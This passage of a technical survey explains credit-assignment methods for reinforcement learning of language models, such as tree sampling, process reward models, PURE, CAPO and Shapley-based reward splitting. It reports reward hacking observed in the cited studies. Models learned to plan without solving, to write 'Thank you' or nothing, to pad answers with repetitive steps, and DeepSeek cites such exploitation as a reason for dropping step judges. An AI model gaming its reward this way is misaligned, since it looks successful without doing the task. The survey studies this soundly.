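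TreeRPO also scales credits by dividing by $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the siblings' average value, instead of by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation would give sibling values of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 the same credits as 0, 0, 1 and 1, which are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Both sets average 0.5, so TreeRPO divides by 0.25 and the credits become ±0.04 for the first set and ±2 for the second. A small difference in value therefore no longer counts as much as a large one.

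All of these methods beat GRPO or ordinary sampling in their own tests, but the comparisons rarely isolate the effect of credit assignment. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, TreeRL averaged 44.5% over six mathematics and programming benchmarks, against 41.6% for ordinary sampling. But TreeRL trained on 30 responses per prompt and the baseline on 16. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the tree's responses, the average was about 41.3%. In this experiment, the benefit of tree credit depended on the extra responses, which the tree could generate with little additional compute. With the extra responses included, removing the comparison with the parent lowered the score by 1.3 points, so local credit did seem to help in that setting.

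TreeRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 19.0% to 35.5% over four mathematics benchmarks, 2.9 points more than GRPO, with answers 18.1% shorter. Its settings allow up to 584 segments per question, while GRPO's eight responses of at most 1,152 tokens each come to 24 segments of the same length. Many branches finish early, so TreeRPO generates less than 24 times as much text as GRPO, but the study doesn't include a GRPO run with an equal amount of text.

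TEMPO's comparison is fairer on this point, since every method used six responses per question. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 87.0% on MATH with TEMPO, 82.4% with GRPO and 81.6% with PPO. In a separate test with the same model and groups of three to nine responses, TEMPO beat GRPO by only 0.5 to 2 points. Tran and colleagues do not explain why this gain was smaller. They also found that the model improved faster on prompts whose responses diverged at more points early on. This fits their account, although such prompts may simply be easier to learn from.

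### Trees for agents

A model that uses tools works in distinct steps, in each of which it writes some reasoning, makes a call and reads the result. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses these steps as tree nodes. Its method, Tree-GRPO, starts $M$ independent attempts, picks $N$ random steps in each, and has the model continue from each of those steps to the end. A new branch takes half the work of a full attempt on average, so generating $M(1+N)$ responses takes about as much work as $M(1 + N/2)$ full attempts. For example, two trees with two extra branches each give six responses for the work of about four.

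Each response gets a single number, the sum of two normalised scores. The first compares its reward with those of the other responses in its tree, and the second compares it with those of all responses to the prompt. Every step in a response gets the same number, but net credit differs between steps because responses share some of them. The first scores sum to zero across a tree, so they largely cancel on a step that all the tree's responses share and take effect only after the fork.

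The researchers tested these parts separately on questions that need several searches, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a budget of four attempts:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO with independent attempts | 31.8 |
| Tree, comparison within the tree only | Training collapsed |
| Tree, comparison with all responses only | 33.8 |
| Tree, both comparisons | 36.8 |

So for the same total compute, responses that take less compute to generate account for 2 points of the gain, and the comparison within the tree accounts for another 3. The collapse is unsurprising because each tree held only three responses. With seven per tree, the within-tree comparison worked on its own. GRPO with 16 attempts reached 33.9%, still below Tree-GRPO with four. The gains were smaller on larger models, at 1.4 points for 7 billion parameters and 3.5 for 14 billion.

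The only tool in these experiments was a search engine, so feeding the text up to a given step back into the model was enough to resume from that step.

Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO), which Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for repeated states among completed attempts, so it never has to resume one. If two attempts at a shopping task reach the same results page and click on different products, GiGPO groups those clicks and compares them. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes GiGPO as a two-level version of GRPO that adds this step-level credit to the usual credit for the whole attempt. The two attempts have different prefixes even though they share the page, so part of the difference in outcome may come from what happened earlier. Using the comparison as a baseline still adds no bias on average if the baseline uses only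 the other attempts' rewards.

### Step credit in ordinary groups

The agreement about the openings in the four-leaf example holds for any group. Sullivan and Koller prove it for GRPO with one update per batch and equal weight for every token. If $k$ responses share a stretch of text, their credits multiply the same gradient $g$, and

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (R_i - \bar R)\,g = k\,(\bar R_{\text{shared}} - \bar R)\,g,$$

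where $\bar R$ is the average reward of the group and $\bar R_{\text{shared}}$ that of the $k$ responses. GRPO therefore makes the same update as a method that scores the shared stretch by the average outcome of the responses that contain it. The original GRPO formula, which divides by each response's length, satisfies this only if the responses are equally long.

To see how often this happens, they trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as in the SPO-tree test on mathematics problems. With groups of six responses, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained some responses that shared a longer prefix than the whole group did. With groups of 36, all 1,100 did. A group counts even if the shared prefix is only one token longer, so these figures are weak evidence of how much text overlapped. The overlapping share of each response grew considerably during training, as accuracy levelled off.

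GRPO therefore gives some step credit. When responses share an opening, a single update already contains an estimate of how good that opening is, with no extra sampling and no change to the algorithm. Text that appears in only one response still gets no step credit. Even after a fork, the implicit credit uses the average of the whole group as its baseline, so it lacks the local comparison that a tree adds. GRPO also has no process reward model in the usual sense, because no part of it learns to judge steps.

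Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in the factor $k$. In their example, three of six responses start with the same tokens and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The responses with the shared opening average 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so GRPO makes that opening less likely even though it led to the best response, and it counts the penalty three times, once for each response. Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution to the loss by the number of responses that share it.

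But the factor $k$ belongs in the gradient. The opening did worse than average, and exact advantages would also discourage it if its true value were below average. Common prefixes count more because the model writes them more often, and the proof that uniform credit is right on average depends on this. Suppose ten responses share a prefix that does 0.4 better than the group average. Nine continue with "So" and one with "Thus", their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the choice doesn't affect the reward. Each "So" changes the logit of "So" by 0.1 × 0.4 = +0.04, and the "Thus" changes it by −0.9 × 0.4 = −0.36. Under GRPO, the nine increases cancel the decrease. Under λ-GRPO, each word counts once, so the logit falls by 0.32. After a prefix that does worse than average, the logit rises instead. λ-GRPO therefore encourages variety after good openings and discourages it after bad ones, which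 may be useful but changes the objective.

In a small artificial task where the best path lay among bad ones, GPT-2 found that path more often with λ-GRPO than with GRPO in all six settings. On five mathematics benchmarks, λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across two small models and two settings. The Qwen model averaged 55.8% with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with GRPO in one setting, and 57.4% and 53.9% in the other. In the first setting, however, GRPO had made the model worse than it was before training, when it averaged 51.8%.

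### What branching costs

Responses that share a prefix share its luck. In the earlier two-token example, where A and B are equally likely and lead to success 90% and 10% of the time, the average of four independent responses has a variance of 0.25/4 = 0.0625. With two openings and two endings each, it is

$$\frac{0.16}{2} + \frac{0.09}{4} = 0.1025,$$

where 0.16 is the variance of the value after the opening and 0.09 the remaining variance of the outcome. The four leaves are worth about 2.4 independent responses as evidence of the success rate. More endings hardly help, because even an unlimited number would leave a variance of 0.08. Half of the time, moreover, both openings are the same and the tree can't compare A with B at all.

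A tree's responses resemble each other more than the same number of independent ones, and Ji and colleagues warn that using fewer trees narrows exploration. For the same amount of text, however, trees can produce more variety. In a test without training, TreeRL's 30 responses included a correct answer to 56.9% of problems, compared with 52.4% for 16 independent responses. Other methods try to stop branches from converging. LATR, described in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), looks ahead along each branch and removes those that say the same thing in different words. *CATPO* (2026) points out that a tree whose leaves all get the same score provides no contrast, and is as useless for training as an ordinary group whose responses all do.

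Generating fewer tokens does not necessarily take less time. TreeRL's sampling was about twice as slow as ordinary sampling, because branching has to wait for the first responses and current software is not built for it. Yang and colleagues also call TreeRPO's current sampling time-consuming.

Results also depend on where a response is cut. All tokens in a segment share its credit, so a long segment can hide a mistake. In the earlier response about odd numbers, a segment that covered the pairing, the miscount and the correction would earn +0.45, so even the miscount would get positive credit. With SPO-chain, ending a segment every two cutpoints worked slightly better than every five, but every hundred was much worse. Cutting by cutpoints also worked better than cutting at line breaks or into pieces of equal length, while using less sampling. *TRACE* (2026) keeps the credit rules of TreeRPO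 and Tree-GRPO and changes only which prefixes the model branches from.

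## Scoring steps with a trained judge

Estimating credit from continuations requires generating new text for every response. A *process reward model* moves most of that computation to before training. It is a language model trained to score each step of a solution, usually in a single pass over the existing text. It resembles PPO's critic, but developers usually train it in advance and keep it fixed. Many process reward models also predict whether a step is correct, rather than how likely the current model is to succeed after it.

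### Labels from people, then from sampling

Early judges were trained on human labels. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used annotators to mark the first major mistake in a model's solution to a GSM8K problem. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels for 1,560 solutions. At each step of a new solution, a 70-billion-parameter model generated 96 candidates and the judge selected one. The model was later trained on the completed solutions.

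The resulting model got 12.9% of final answers wrong, compared with 12.7% when the judge had learned only from final correctness. Among correct answers, 3.8% contained a flawed step with the judge trained on human labels and 3.4% with the outcome-trained judge. The human labels therefore brought no measurable gain, possibly because the outcome-trained judge's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcomes it had learned from.

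For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected a far larger dataset, PRM800K, with 800,000 step labels covering 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Their judge scores a solution by multiplying its predicted probabilities that each step is correct. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 solutions gave the correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained judge and 61.3% for majority vote.

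In this experiment, Lightman and colleagues used the judge to select among finished answers. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and left reinforcement learning for later work. Selection is an easier test for a judge than reinforcement learning, because the model writing the solutions has not learned to exploit the judge's errors.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. For each step, a separate model completed the solution eight times from that point. The step's "soft" label is the fraction of these completions that reach the correct answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. They trained their judge on the hard labels because these fit a standard language-modelling setup.

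Hard labels are lenient. A prefix with value $p$ gets a label of 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^8$, which is 94% at $p = 0.3$. In the earlier response about odd numbers, the miscount lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.3, but it would usually still count as a good step.

Even so, the judge helped in training. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained using PPO with a reward after each step reached 84.1% on GSM8K and 33.0% on MATH, compared with 81.8% and 31.3% when a trained judge scored the whole solution. The study did not compare the step judge with a program that checks the final answer, which is the usual outcome reward now. These early results showed how to build such a judge, but they give little evidence about whether it improves on current training.

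### Sums and minimums

The usual way to train on step scores is to treat them as rewards. If the judge gives step $i$ a score $r_i$, each token in step $k$ of an $n$-step response receives

$$r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_n,$$

minus a baseline. The trouble is that every additional step with a positive score raises the total, just as it does when Q-values serve as rewards. Suppose a correct solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, which add up to 2.6. Another response restates the question five times, earning 0.95 each time, and then makes a mistake that scores −0.6. Its total is 4.15. The lowest scores, 0.8 and −0.6, rank the two responses correctly.

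*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURE, a training method based on this idea. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that lowest score, and later steps receive zero. For a response from one of the paper's runs, the table shows the credit each step gets under both rules before a baseline is subtracted. The response's first three steps only plan the solution.

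| Step | Judge's score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
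| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Summing the step scores rewards the planning and discourages every step of the solution, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. Taking the minimum score instead discourages every step up to the worst mistake.

In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum. It replaces each score with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

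and adds up the results as before. A small $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With $T = 0.1$, the value used in training, the first five steps in the table receive about −0.66, the next two −0.58, and the last two almost nothing.

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a judge they had trained on PRM800K. Training collapsed after 25 steps with the sum but stayed stable for at least 200 with the minimum. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent. For the last column, the model received an outcome reward on one problem in ten and the judge's scores on all of them.

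| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Judge only | Judge and some outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Runs with the judge needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. The judge alone did about as well as outcome rewards, and combining the two did better. The 53.3% depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and the other two versions each scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the average scores of that model's three versions are within 0.7 points of one another. The gains on the other two models are spread more evenly.

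Using the minimum also loses most of the fine detail in the judge's scores, because all steps up to the worst one get nearly the same credit. It doesn't reward recovery from a mistake either. If the miscount in the odd-numbers response had the lowest score, the pairing that made the solution possible would be penalized along with it, and the correction would get no credit from the judge.

### Scoring progress

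A judge can also predict how much a step changes the chance of success. Restating the question is perfectly correct, but it makes no progress. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, add such a prediction to the outcome reward, so the credit for step $a_h$ after prefix $s_h$ is

$$Q^\pi(s_h, a_h) + \alpha\, A^\mu(s_h, a_h).$$

The first term is the chance that the model in training, $\pi$, succeeds after the step. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, is the step's advantage when another policy, the *prover* $\mu$, finishes the solution.

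If the prover were the model itself, the second term would on average only increase the step size, because $Q^\pi$ and $A^\pi$ differ only by a baseline. The prover therefore has to be a different policy. It must also be neither too weak nor too strong, because a prover that always fails or always succeeds gives every step an advantage of zero.

One way to get a suitable prover is to give the model $K$ attempts and count any success. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $Q$, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. Suppose a good step leaves the model with a 15% chance of success and a bad one with 5%. The gap of 0.10 grows to 0.29 with four attempts, but shrinks to 0.04 with 64, because the prover nearly always succeeds after either step. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from one idealised update. The bound rises as the prover's advantages distinguish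 more strongly between the model's possible steps, and falls if the prover and the model rank those steps in opposite ways.

A different prover can give credit to a step that the model cannot yet exploit. In the earlier program example, the model's expected score is 0.1 after choosing the fast algorithm and 0.7 after choosing the simple one. If the prover is an expert who always writes the best available code, the scores are 1.0 and 0.8, so the two choices have advantages of +0.1 and −0.1. When $\alpha$ is above 3, the combined credit is higher for the fast algorithm.

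The theorem that advantages can replace the original reward concerns the sum of advantages over a whole response. This method credits each step only with its own advantage, so the theorem does not cover it. The expected update can therefore differ from the gradient of the success rate, and a badly chosen prover could push the model toward a lower success rate.

Setlur and colleagues trained judges to predict the prover's advantages and used them to train Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the 2-billion model reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. That comparison excludes the compute used to sample continuations for training the judge. The trained models also solved more problems when given up to 128 attempts. A 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models.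 By contrast, rewarding steps with the Q-values of strong provers produced models that only rephrased the question.

### Step rewards from log-probabilities

*Implicit* process rewards require no step labels. The judge is a language model $\pi_\phi$, and its reward for a token comes from comparing its probability with that of a reference model:

$$r_\phi(s_t, y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

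If $\beta = 0.05$ and the judge gives a token a probability of 0.6 where the reference gives 0.3, the token's reward is $0.05 \log 2 \approx 0.035$. To train the judge, developers sum the rewards over a response to get $S$, then fit $1/(1+e^{-S})$ to the outcome, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The judge thus learns to give tokens in correct responses a higher probability than the reference does, and tokens in wrong responses a lower one.

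*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) tested such judges by having them select among finished solutions. Adding step labels to the training data did not improve the results further. But the outcome labels constrain only a response's total score, much as in the conversion theorem of Jia and colleagues. How the judge divides that total among tokens depends on how it generalises across responses, and the theorem gives little reason to think this division is right for text.

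*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduced PRIME, which uses these rewards in reinforcement learning without having to define a step. The judge stays up to date because it keeps learning from the outcomes of new responses while the model trains. According to the survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, each token's credit combines the implicit rewards with the outcome reward, using leave-one-out baselines and no division by the standard deviation.

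Reinforcement learning with PRIME improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by an average of 15.1%. The model then beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version on seven reasoning benchmarks with a tenth of the training data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the token rewards. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the PRIME model averaged 48.9%, and their own model trained only on outcomes averaged 48.3%. The two recipes differ in other ways, but the small gap is little reason to credit the token rewards with most of PRIME's improvement.

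*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only with right-or-wrong outcomes. The judge in that paper is instead trained on pairs of attempts at the same task, so that the better attempt gets the higher total score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes other ways to avoid step labels, including having a model evaluate its own reasoning.

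### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

- General reasoning has no obvious division into steps.
- Automatic labels for steps may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- Training against a judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the model learns to score well without solving the task, and retraining the judge costs compute and complicates the process.

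DeepSeek found the judges useful for ranking finished responses and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It adds that its failure does not show the approach cannot work. DeepSeek gives no figures for these attempts, so its account is better evidence that it decided against the judges than of how large the problem was.

Cheng and colleagues found that their models exploited the judge in other ways besides planning without solving. Some learned to put an entire solution into one enormous step, because one version of the baseline penalised responses with more steps. Others wrote only "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The judge scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless remark can get a high score even if nothing follows it.

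Using the minimum delayed this behaviour but did not prevent it. When the judge's scores were the only reward, the model eventually exploited them in every experiment, at step 270 in one case. Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems kept training stable at the standard settings. But when the researchers doubled the weight of the judge's scores, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first warning signs. The model had begun to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in the correct answer. The answer checker accepted them, and the judge's training data contained nothing like them.

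That is an example of *drift*, where the model's responses move away from those the judge was trained on. If the judge scores progress, the correct scores also change as the model improves. Once the model can recover easily from a certain mistake, that mistake reduces its chance of success by less. Judging whether a calculation is correct avoids this second problem, because correctness does not depend on which model continues from it.

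A fixed judge can remain useful despite drift. Setlur and colleagues found that theirs kept helping after the model had become much better than the prover. In preliminary experiments with models that had first learned from written solutions, Uesato and colleagues saw no significant difference between retraining the judge and keeping it fixed. However, they trained for only five rounds, so the models had less opportunity to exploit the judge's weaknesses than they would in a long run.

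### Language models as step critics

Instead of training a special judge, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, ask an ordinary language model to list the incorrect steps in a response. It does so four times, and a vote decides which steps count as wrong. Each token then receives

$$2R - \mathbb{1}[\text{the token is in a wrong step}],$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward and the second term is 1 for tokens in wrong steps and 0 for all others. The trainer subtracts the average over all tokens in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

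Suppose half of the tokens in a group belong to correct responses and a fifth of all tokens are in wrong steps. The average is then 0.8, and the credits before scaling are:

| Token | Reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response, sound step | 2 | +1.2 |
| Correct response, wrong step | 1 | +0.2 |
| Wrong response, sound step | 0 | −0.8 |
| Wrong response, wrong step | −1 | −1.8 |

The final answer still affects a step's credit more than the judge's score does. A miscount in a correct response gets much less credit than the steps around it, but it can still get a little. Training still discourages good steps in a failed response.

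A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 34.8% on four mathematics benchmarks with CAPO and 31.2% with GRPO. It had averaged 31.3% before reinforcement learning, so GRPO did not raise its average and was a weak baseline. A more informative control, which used the same 72-billion-parameter critic as CAPO to judge only whole responses, averaged 31.1%. This suggests that the gain came from judging steps and not simply from access to a larger model. On three smaller models, CAPO led GRPO by about 2 points.

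The penalty's weight also matters. When Xie and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 30.2% to 26.2%. They report that too large a penalty leads to long responses made of simple, correct steps. The padding problem recurs even though this critic only subtracts reward. Extra correct steps don't raise a response's total reward, but they increase the share of its tokens that belong to correct steps.

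### Locating errors by running the program

Programs allow a more objective check, because one can watch what they do. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, a workshop paper from March, run a failing program and a known correct solution on the same test. They look for the first point at which the two programs' internal states differ. If the tokens responsible form a span $\mathcal{T}$ and the program's credit is $c$, then

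$$\text{credit per token} = \begin{cases} c/|\mathcal{T}| & \text{inside } \mathcal{T}, \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

If a 400-token program has a credit of −0.5 and its error is 10 tokens long, each of those 10 tokens receives −0.05. Under uniform credit with length averaging, each of the 400 tokens would receive −0.00125. The same method applies to errors that stop the program from running, using the location that the compiler or interpreter reports. Programs that are correct, or too different from the reference to compare, keep uniform credit.

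A language model still has to match the recorded states to the code, but it only has to locate an error, not decide whether the program is correct. With a 7-billion-parameter model locating errors, a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model reached 82.1% on HumanEval and 68.9% on MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Training took 18% longer than with GRPO, which reached 79.0% and 67.4%. Using a language model's critiques directly as rewards gave only 76.3% and 66.1%.

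Kumar and colleagues argue that the method does not simply transfer knowledge from the helper model, because a model trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter helper scored 78.9% on HumanEval, while the helper scored only 70.7%. But the trained model had scored 78.6% before training, and GRPO did slightly better on both benchmarks without any helper. This control therefore shows that locating errors well takes a capable helper, but it does not settle whether the method transfers knowledge.

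Their training prompts also include constraints taken from the correct solution, which the GRPO run did not have. When they credited random or later parts of the program instead, most of the gain disappeared, which is better evidence that location matters than the comparison with GRPO. The method requires a known solution for every training problem, and only about 35% of the samples were close enough to correct for the comparison of states to apply.

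### Process rewards in 2026

Researchers are still studying process rewards in 2026, but the standard published recipe for training reasoning does not use them. That recipe is still GRPO with one number per response.

Much of the newer work concerns agents, where final rewards are rarer and the correctness of an intermediate action is often hard to judge. Zhang examined 42 credit-assignment papers in full, 27 of them on agents or groups of agents, and found that 32 of the 42 propose ways to handle steps that cannot be checked directly. The papers were not selected at random, so the proportion may not hold for the field.

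Some step rewards now come from the task itself rather than from a trained judge. Examples include program execution, the proof checker in the Lean method, and the tool-call rewards in TACO. These rewards are harder to exploit than a judge's scores, but they exist only for certain tasks.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (June 2026) argues that developers should evaluate a judge by how well a model learns from it. Its method, PRISM, trains the judge to tell better steps from worse ones and adds difficult wrong examples without new human labels. Zhang advises comparing a judge's scores with actual continuations. A trainer can do this by using the judge to pick out candidate decisive segments, then sampling continuations from their boundaries.

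## Splitting the final reward among tokens after the fact

*Reward redistribution* methods divide the final reward among the tokens of a finished response, without sampling continuations or training a judge of steps. This usually takes little compute, because the model only has to process existing text. The difficulty is finding a rule that gives larger shares to the steps that mattered.

### Predicting the return from each prefix

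*RUDDER* (2018), by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, introduced the idea for tasks in which the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. As *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains, RUDDER trains a recurrent network to predict the final return (the total reward) from every prefix of an episode. Each step's credit is the change in this prediction, so step $t$ receives $\hat G(s_{t+1}) - \hat G(s_t)$, where $\hat G(s_t)$ is the prediction at prefix $s_t$. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the credits over $T$ steps add up to $\hat G(s_{T+1}) - \hat G(s_1)$. If the last prediction equals the actual reward $R$, this total is $R - \hat G(s_1)$, and adding $\hat G(s_1)$ to the first step's credit makes the total $R$.

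For text, this difference is the same as $\delta_t$, the change in a critic's prediction across one token. A perfect predictor would again give exact advantages. RUDDER fits its predictor to observed returns, whereas critics are often trained partly on their own later predictions.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes RUDDER's goal as making the expected future reward zero. Perfect predictions achieve this because the credits after prefix $s_t$ add up to $R - V(s_t)$, which averages to zero. The learner then needs only a step's own credit to evaluate that step.

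Credits can sum to the correct total even when individual steps get the wrong credit. In the earlier response about odd numbers, a perfect predictor would assign −0.60 to the miscount and +0.65 to the correction. If a predictor failed to detect the miscount, its prediction would stay at 0.90 and then rise to 0.95 at the correction, so the two steps would get 0 and +0.05. The credits for the whole response sum to +0.5 in both cases.

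*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors to RUDDER. One fits step rewards by least squares so that they add up to the return, much like the regression that Jia and colleagues analysed. Another spreads the return evenly over the steps. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) tries to improve the predictor by having a language model read other responses to the same prompt, along with their rewards, before it predicts the value of a prefix. These responses show the predictor what earns a reward and how the model being trained currently tends to reason, and they make its predictions much more accurate.

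### RREDCoT and the reference solution

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, adapt RUDDER to reasoning models without training a predictor or generating new text. They cut a response at line breaks and similar markers, then merge the neighbouring segments with the least entropy until few enough remain. After each segment, they measure how probable the model finds the reference answer $y^*$ and a reference solution $u^*$. The raw credit for segment $t$ is

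$$\big[p(y^* \mid s_{t+1}) - p(y^* \mid s_t)\big] + \big[p(u^* \mid s_{t+1}) - p(u^* \mid s_t)\big].$$

The first bracket measures whether the model could now answer correctly if it stopped reasoning, and the second measures whether it has moved closer to a known solution. The trainer scales these numbers and multiplies them by the response's usual group credit.

Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. The value of a prefix includes the probability of every correct solution, but RREDCoT counts only the reference solutions, so it underestimates the value. Suppose the reference solution uses algebra and the model starts a geometric proof that it can complete reliably. The chance of success rises, but the algebraic solution becomes less probable, so a good step can lose credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues say the estimates could even be "nonsensical" when a problem has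 several very different solutions. They expect this to be rare because mathematics problems have unique solutions up to symbolic rewriting. Uniqueness is plausible for final answers but less so for derivations.

Their main test trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 500 steps, with responses of up to 25,000 tokens. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Minerva | MATH500 |
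|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.2 | 42.9 | 26.7 | 90.6 | 78.1 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 91.5 | 80.4 |
| RREDCoT | 90.8 | 58.3 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 82.3 |

RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four of the five benchmarks and slightly worse on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has 30 questions and the model tried each one eight times, so the 1.7-point deficit comes to four attempts out of 240. Both methods ran for the same number of steps, but RREDCoT used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute. It also had reference solutions, which GRPO never uses, so some of the gain may come from them.

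A smaller experiment removed this advantage by using the model's own answers as the reference. After a short run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat a published GRPO-trained version on three benchmarks and lost on two.

### Attention weights and Shapley values

When the reward comes from a learned preference model, that model can also guide the split. In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed *attention-based credit*, which divides the reward in proportion to the attention weights in the reward model's last layer. These weights determine how much the model draws on each token when it computes the score. In *SCAR* (2025), Cao, Zhang and colleagues object that attention weights are never negative, so a harmful phrase in a good response still gets a positive share. They add that much of the relevant processing happens in earlier layers. RED (2024) scores every prefix with the reward model and credits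 each token with the change in score. This is RUDDER's rule with the existing reward model as the predictor, although that model was trained on complete responses rather than prefixes.

SCAR uses *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It treats the segments of a response as the members. For a set $S$ of segments, $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for the response with all other segments blanked out. A segment's credit is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over all orders in which the segments could be put in place:

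$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of segments. The credits add up to the score of the full response minus the score of an empty one, which SCAR sets to zero.

Suppose a solution consists of a setup and a calculation. The chance of success is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with only the setup, 0.1 with only the calculation and 0.9 with both. The setup adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.8 if the calculation is already there, so its Shapley credit is the average, 0.6. The calculation adds nothing by itself and 0.4 after the setup, so it gets 0.2. Crediting each part in the order it was written gives 0.4 to both. Both splits add up to 0.8, but the Shapley split gives the setup more because the calculation doesn't help without it.

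For training, the order of writing matters. The model chooses the calculation when the setup is already on the page, and at that point the right calculation raises the chance of success by 0.4. Suppose the model is equally likely to write the right calculation or a useless one, which leaves the chance of success at 0.1 with or without the setup:

| After the setup, the model writes | Credit in order of writing (setup, calculation) | Shapley credit (setup, calculation) |
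|---|---|---|
| The right calculation | +0.4, +0.4 | +0.6, +0.2 |
| A useless calculation | +0.4, −0.4 | +0.2, −0.2 |

The setup's credit averages +0.4 under both rules, but its Shapley credit depends on what the model wrote afterwards, which reintroduces noise from later tokens that exact advantages would remove. The calculation gets half the credit it should, and the sign can be wrong. For example, a calculation might have a 0.9 chance of solving the problem by itself but contradict the setup, lowering the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3. Its Shapley credit would still be +0.3.

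Cao and colleagues prove that replacing the final reward with Shapley credits leaves the best policy unchanged, because the credits add up to the final reward. Individual steps' updates can still be wrong. PPO credits a step only with the rewards from that step onward, so its update for the calculation omits the part of the calculation's contribution that the Shapley rule assigned to the earlier setup.

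Exact Shapley values also need a score for every subset of segments, more than a million for 20 segments. SCAR therefore groups words into phrases or sentences and computes *Owen values* by adding or removing whole groups at a time. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and instruction following, SCAR learned faster and reached higher reward than training with either a single final reward or attention-based credit. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization (OSPO)* (Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to models that make personalised recommendations.

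*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures a step's contribution in mathematical reasoning by rearranging the steps into alternative chains. It reports accuracy gains of up to 11.6%, up to 18.1% fewer tokens, and better results than VinePPO and SPO. Steps with zero credit can be cut, which helps explain the shorter responses. But a step that is useful wherever it appears may still have been a poor choice at the point where the model wrote it.

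### Hindsight and Bayes' rule

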